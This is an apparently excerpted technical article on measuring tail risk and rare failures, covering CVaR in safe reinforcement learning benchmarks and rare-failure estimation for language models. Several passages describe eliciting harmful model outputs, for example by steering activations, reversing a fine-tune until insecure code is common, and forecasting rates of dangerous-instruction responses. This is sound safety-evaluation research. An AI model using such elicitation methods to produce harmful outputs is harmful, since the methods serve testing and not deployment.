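Discounting alone can make an episode's discounted cost very different from its total cost. Suppose an episode of 1,000 steps has a hundred unsafe steps, each with a cost of 1, and γ = 0.99. The total cost is 100 wherever the unsafe steps fall, but the discounted cost from the first state is 63 if they come at the start and 0.007 if they come at the end. A safety limit on total cost therefore needs to be converted before it is compared with the critic's CVaR. If unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode, a total cost of 25 corresponds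 to a discounted cost of about 2.5 at the start, so comparing the CVaR directly with 25 makes the limit ten times too loose.

The critic also conditions on what the agent can already see. Suppose one room layout in ten always leads to a cost of 100 and the others cost nothing. Once the agent sees the layout, the cost is certain, so a perfect critic gives CVaRs of 100 for the bad layout and 0 for the rest, which average to 10, but the CVaR at p = 10% across all episodes is 100.

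### How many episodes the test needs

With 100 episodes and p = 10%, the CVaR estimate is the average of the ten costliest episodes. For n independent episodes, its standard error is approximately

√([S² + (1 − p)(CVaR − VaR)²]/(np))

where S² is the variance of the losses beyond the VaR. If these losses exceed the VaR by an exponentially distributed amount that averages 50, the standard error is 22 with 100 episodes and 7 with 1,000. A 95% interval from 100 episodes then extends about 43 in each direction. At p = 1%, the estimate from 100 episodes is simply the worst one.

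Bootstrapping, in its statistical sense, is a common way to get an interval without a formula. The designer redraws n episodes from the recorded ones many times, with replacement, and recalculates the CVaR each time. No redrawn sample can contain a loss worse than the worst one recorded, so the interval is too narrow when the recorded episodes don't include the extremes. For example, if the risky action with the 1% chance of a crash is tried 100 times without crashing, the interval has zero width.

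In that case, the designer needs a bound on the failure probability q. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which is where the earlier limit of 3% after 100 tries comes from. If the designer knows that a crash costs 490, the CVaR at p = 10% could be as high as

(0.03 × 490 − 0.07 × 10)/0.1 = 140

although every recorded loss was −10. The true value is 40.

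| Failure probability | Failure-free episodes needed to put the 95% bound there | Episodes for ten expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even ten failures give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a 95% interval from about half the estimate to almost twice it. One failure in a planned run of 3,000 episodes raises the upper bound on the rate from 0.10% to 0.16%. The designer has to fix the number of episodes in advance and restart the count after any change to the policy.

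A short test cannot distinguish a system that works 99.9% of the time from one that works 99.999% of the time, but Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that the difference matters in practice. It matters most when many people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of uses. By that calculation, 9,000 tests without a failure are compatible with 333 failures per million uses.

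### Five standard algorithms on navigation tasks

In their October 2026 study, Tetteh and Fleming applied an episode-level test to five algorithms that limit the mean cost: CPO, FOCOPS, and versions of SAC, PPO and TRPO that add an adjustable penalty for cost. They used three navigation tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, in which a simulated robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout.

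| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO with penalty | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC with penalty | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO with penalty | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO with penalty | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC with penalty | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
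| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO with penalty | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most rows average three or four training runs, but the highest figure comes from a single run. The paper's title fits only the CPO row, where the mean cost stayed within the budget. In the other eight rows, the mean cost also exceeded the budget, so the violation is visible without measuring the tail.

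A later test in the same study, on PointPush1, gives a clearer example. SAC with a penalty had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76, while OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. They give OQ-SAC's ratio of CVaR to mean as 10.2. This must be due to rounding, because costs can't be negative and the CVaR at p = 10% is therefore at most ten times the mean. A ratio of about ten means that almost all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

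By the same inequality, a true mean cost below 2.5 ensures a CVaR below 25 at p = 10%, but a mean just below 25 allows a CVaR of almost 250. The "zero violation" result that Gao and colleagues report for EVO concerns average costs, so it doesn't show whether EVO would pass the tail test.

### Attempts to control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming then examined 38 training runs from four families of stricter methods, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

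- Thirteen runs used a critic that predicts whether the agent will enter a hazard. Some of them maximised reward only where the critic predicted safety.
- Four runs added the remaining cost budget to the state and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget was gone.
- Twelve runs adjusted the cost penalty using the ten most recent training episodes, based on either their CVaR or their mean and standard deviation. At p = 10%, the CVaR of ten episodes is the cost of the worst one, so this is a very noisy signal.
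- Nine runs used a cost critic with 32 quantiles and penalised the average of the highest ones.

Sixteen of the resulting PointGoal1 policies went through the standard test, and none had a CVaR within the budget. With stronger penalties, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, the return was also near zero, and the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420. Each configuration had only one seed. These methods failed with these settings, but a safe policy with a good return may still exist.

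In four locomotion tasks, a simulated robot runs and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. OQ-SAC, which combines quantile cost critics with exploration that favours actions whose reward may be high and whose cost may be low, was safe on every seed on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and on four of five seeds on Walker2d. The fifth seed had a CVaR of 28.3, which is only slightly over the limit given that it averages just ten episodes. On four navigation tasks, none of the three algorithms compared was safe. Their returns averaged at most 7, and their CVaRs ranged from 76 to 475.

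Tetteh and Fleming also tested WCSAC with its Gaussian critic on the locomotion tasks.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR | WCSAC return | WCSAC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 2,756 | 0 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 481 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,016 | 179.8 |

WCSAC was safe on every seed on HalfCheetah and Ant, but it failed at the task on Ant. This result is weak evidence against the Gaussian assumption, because Tetteh and Fleming fixed WCSAC's cost penalty at 5 on every task, whereas OQ-SAC's penalty varied by task between 20 and 30. Keswani and colleagues also ran WCSAC on Ant and reported a return of 2,846 with a mean cost of 10.6, so the implementation and settings clearly affect the result.

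The locomotion results don't show that an agent needs a tail model either. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced OQ-SAC's CVaR penalty with a penalty on the mean cost, the policies were still safe on every seed on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In a one-seed comparison, lowering the mean-cost target from 25 to 10 or 5 also made SAC with a penalty safe on both tasks.

They propose that an algorithm can control the tail when the policy often produces episodes that are both safe and successful. All 200 test episodes of an OQ-SAC policy on HalfCheetah were safe, compared with 7% on PointButton1. The explanation fits the eight tasks, but those with safe tails were all locomotion tasks and the rest were all navigation tasks, so other differences between the two groups could be responsible. Changing the number of hazards on PointGoal1 did not resolve this. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed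 near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177, but two hazards gave a CVaR of 116 and a return below zero. Each setting had only one seed.

Most results in the study come from three seeds and ten tail episodes per policy. They also concern the worst 10% of episodes, which are far more common than rare disasters.

### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling estimates a rare probability by simulating the dangerous conditions too often and then correcting with weights, the same kind of probability ratios that adjust old data for a new policy. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the identity behind this:

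P(failure) = average over test samples of [p(x)/q(x) × 1 if x fails, 0 otherwise]

p is the real distribution of x, and q is the distribution used in the test. Suppose a gust of wind that always causes a crash occurs in one episode out of 10,000. If the designer simulates it in half of all episodes, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand episodes then estimate the crash probability with a standard error of about 3% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million episodes for the same precision. The designer can estimate CVaR by applying the same weights when ranking and averaging the losses.

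Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to harmful answers from language models. They changed a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the changed model and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They left out queries for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so they could not check the estimates for the rarest cases this way. They also found that rewording a query could change the risk by orders of magnitude: for one query to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A precise risk estimate for one test condition may therefore be a poor guide to the risk in similar ones.

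Importance sampling from a modified system gives wrong estimates when that system fails in different ways from the real one. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this with a model they had trained to write secure code. They reversed and exaggerated the effect of the training until insecure code was common. On one task, none of the insecure programs found by testing the trained model directly appeared in the modified model's sample. The importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of the directly measured rate, with an interval from 0.8% to 2%. The interval was narrow because it could not account for the missing programs.

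The main method estimates the original model's failure rate from a single batch of outputs sampled at one level of amplification. The batch gives the failure rate at that level, and the probabilities of the failing outputs show how quickly the logarithm of the rate changes with amplification. The method extends this trend as a straight line back to the original model. On the same task, the estimate was 31% too high. In 41 tests, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. When the amplified sample included nearly all types of failure, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and one extrapolated estimate was five times too high.

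Extrapolation can also miss a type of failure. Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026) extrapolates from a less safe version of a model, and a comment on the paper gives an example of this problem. The tested model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" ten times in a million, but the less safe version almost always says "numbskull". Extrapolation then predicts one insult in a million answers, when the true rate is eleven in a million.

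Multilevel splitting does not need an unsafe version of the policy. The designer runs many episodes, keeps those that come closest to failure, and restarts copies of them from that point with new random events. If one run in ten reaches the next danger level at each of six stages, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs per level estimate this probability with a standard error of 23% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need about 18 million episodes for the same precision. The method requires a simulator that can save and restart an episode, and a danger measure that rises before the failure. Distance to an obstacle works for a slow drift off course but gives no warning of a sudden brake failure.

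In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested a version of splitting on small language models, to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting was often the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more.

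### Searching for failures directly

In an adversarial search, an optimiser changes the starting position, the weather or the behaviour of other agents to make the policy fail. This can reveal failures in hours that random testing would take years to find. The designer can then examine the cause and retrain the policy. But the number of failures found doesn't measure how often the policy would fail in normal use, because the optimiser chose the conditions.

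Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search may find failures too rare to matter in use, and may miss common ones because it searches the wrong set of conditions or gets stuck. A search that finds nothing is therefore not evidence that the failure probability is below any particular value.

The designer can turn a discovered failure into a risk estimate by measuring how often its conditions occur. If a policy crashes whenever the side wind in one corner exceeds a certain speed, weather records may give the probability of such a wind. The designer can also make such winds more frequent in an importance-sampling test, while keeping enough ordinary episodes to reveal other failures.

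### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst of many future queries to a language model will be. They give each test query an elicitation probability P, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be informative even when no test response shows the behaviour, because the model's output probabilities may reveal a small risk. They transform P into the score

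−log(−log P)

and plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score. A straight line through the ten highest scores then gives the forecast for rarer queries. This corresponds to an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 of the generalised Pareto distribution, but for the transformed score.

The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log P by the same factor. If one query in 100 has a P of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a P of at least 10⁻⁴, the factor is two thirds. The forecast is then that one query in 10,000 has a P of at least 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a P of at least 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%.

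The tests used machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a fitted log-normal model, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, so they missed other wordings. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and both sets of queries came from the same source.

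Later work found larger errors with real users' prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to eleven language models, using prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was a response that began with an offensive word. The forecasts underpredicted the worst case for all eleven models.

Their analysis divides the forecast error into several parts. Chance variation in the test scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low, and a tail heavier than exponential makes it too low. The error can be much larger when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the common inputs. Relatedly, Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may depend more on the mix of prompts than on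 the model's outputs.

Angell and colleagues ran a weaker check, using 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. If they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, both sets also contained rewordings of the same queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method in a reinforcement learning grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The risk score was the agent's expected regret on a layout, or how far its return was expected to fall short of the best possible. Layouts with many traps made up 0.15% of the total. A test set of 96 layouts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 1,920 contained about three on average. They designed the task so that the forecast would usually fail.

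Training the agent to make the forecast more accurate reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for higher return reduced it by a factor of 15. A further correction fitted to the training layouts raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively. The method needs examples of the rare layouts during training, so it can't correct a forecast for a hazard missing from them.

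### When to reject a tail estimate

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the worst episode changes the CVaR greatly | Too few tail episodes | Run more episodes or report a larger p |
| The estimated failure rate is exactly zero | The test found no failures | Report the 3/n bound |
| One or two failures carry most of the importance weight | The test conditions differ too much from the real ones | Sample closer to real conditions |
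| Two methods disagree by more than their intervals allow | A missing type of failure, or a trend that isn't straight | Compare both with direct counts where failures are common enough |
| The worst episodes have a different cause from the rest | Several hazards mixed together | Estimate each hazard separately |
| The critic's converted CVaR differs from the measured one | Critic error | Rely on the measured value and retrain |

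Different methods can agree and still be wrong. For one code task with a failure rate of 8 in 100,000, all three estimates that Reichherzer and colleagues compared were too low, by factors of about 8, 18 and 24. Their method gives no extrapolated estimate when more than half the amplified outputs fail, when there are fewer than two failures, or when the failure rate does not rise with amplification. A designer can set similar rules before looking at the results.

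If more testing can't fix the problem, the designer should base the decision on an upper bound instead of the best estimate. When that bound is too high, reducing the possible loss may be easier than proving that it is rare. A lower speed limit for a robot or a cap on a trading position limits the loss from a failure, even one that no test has found. A gradual release also provides data from real conditions, but it is suitable only if the owner can absorb the early failures.
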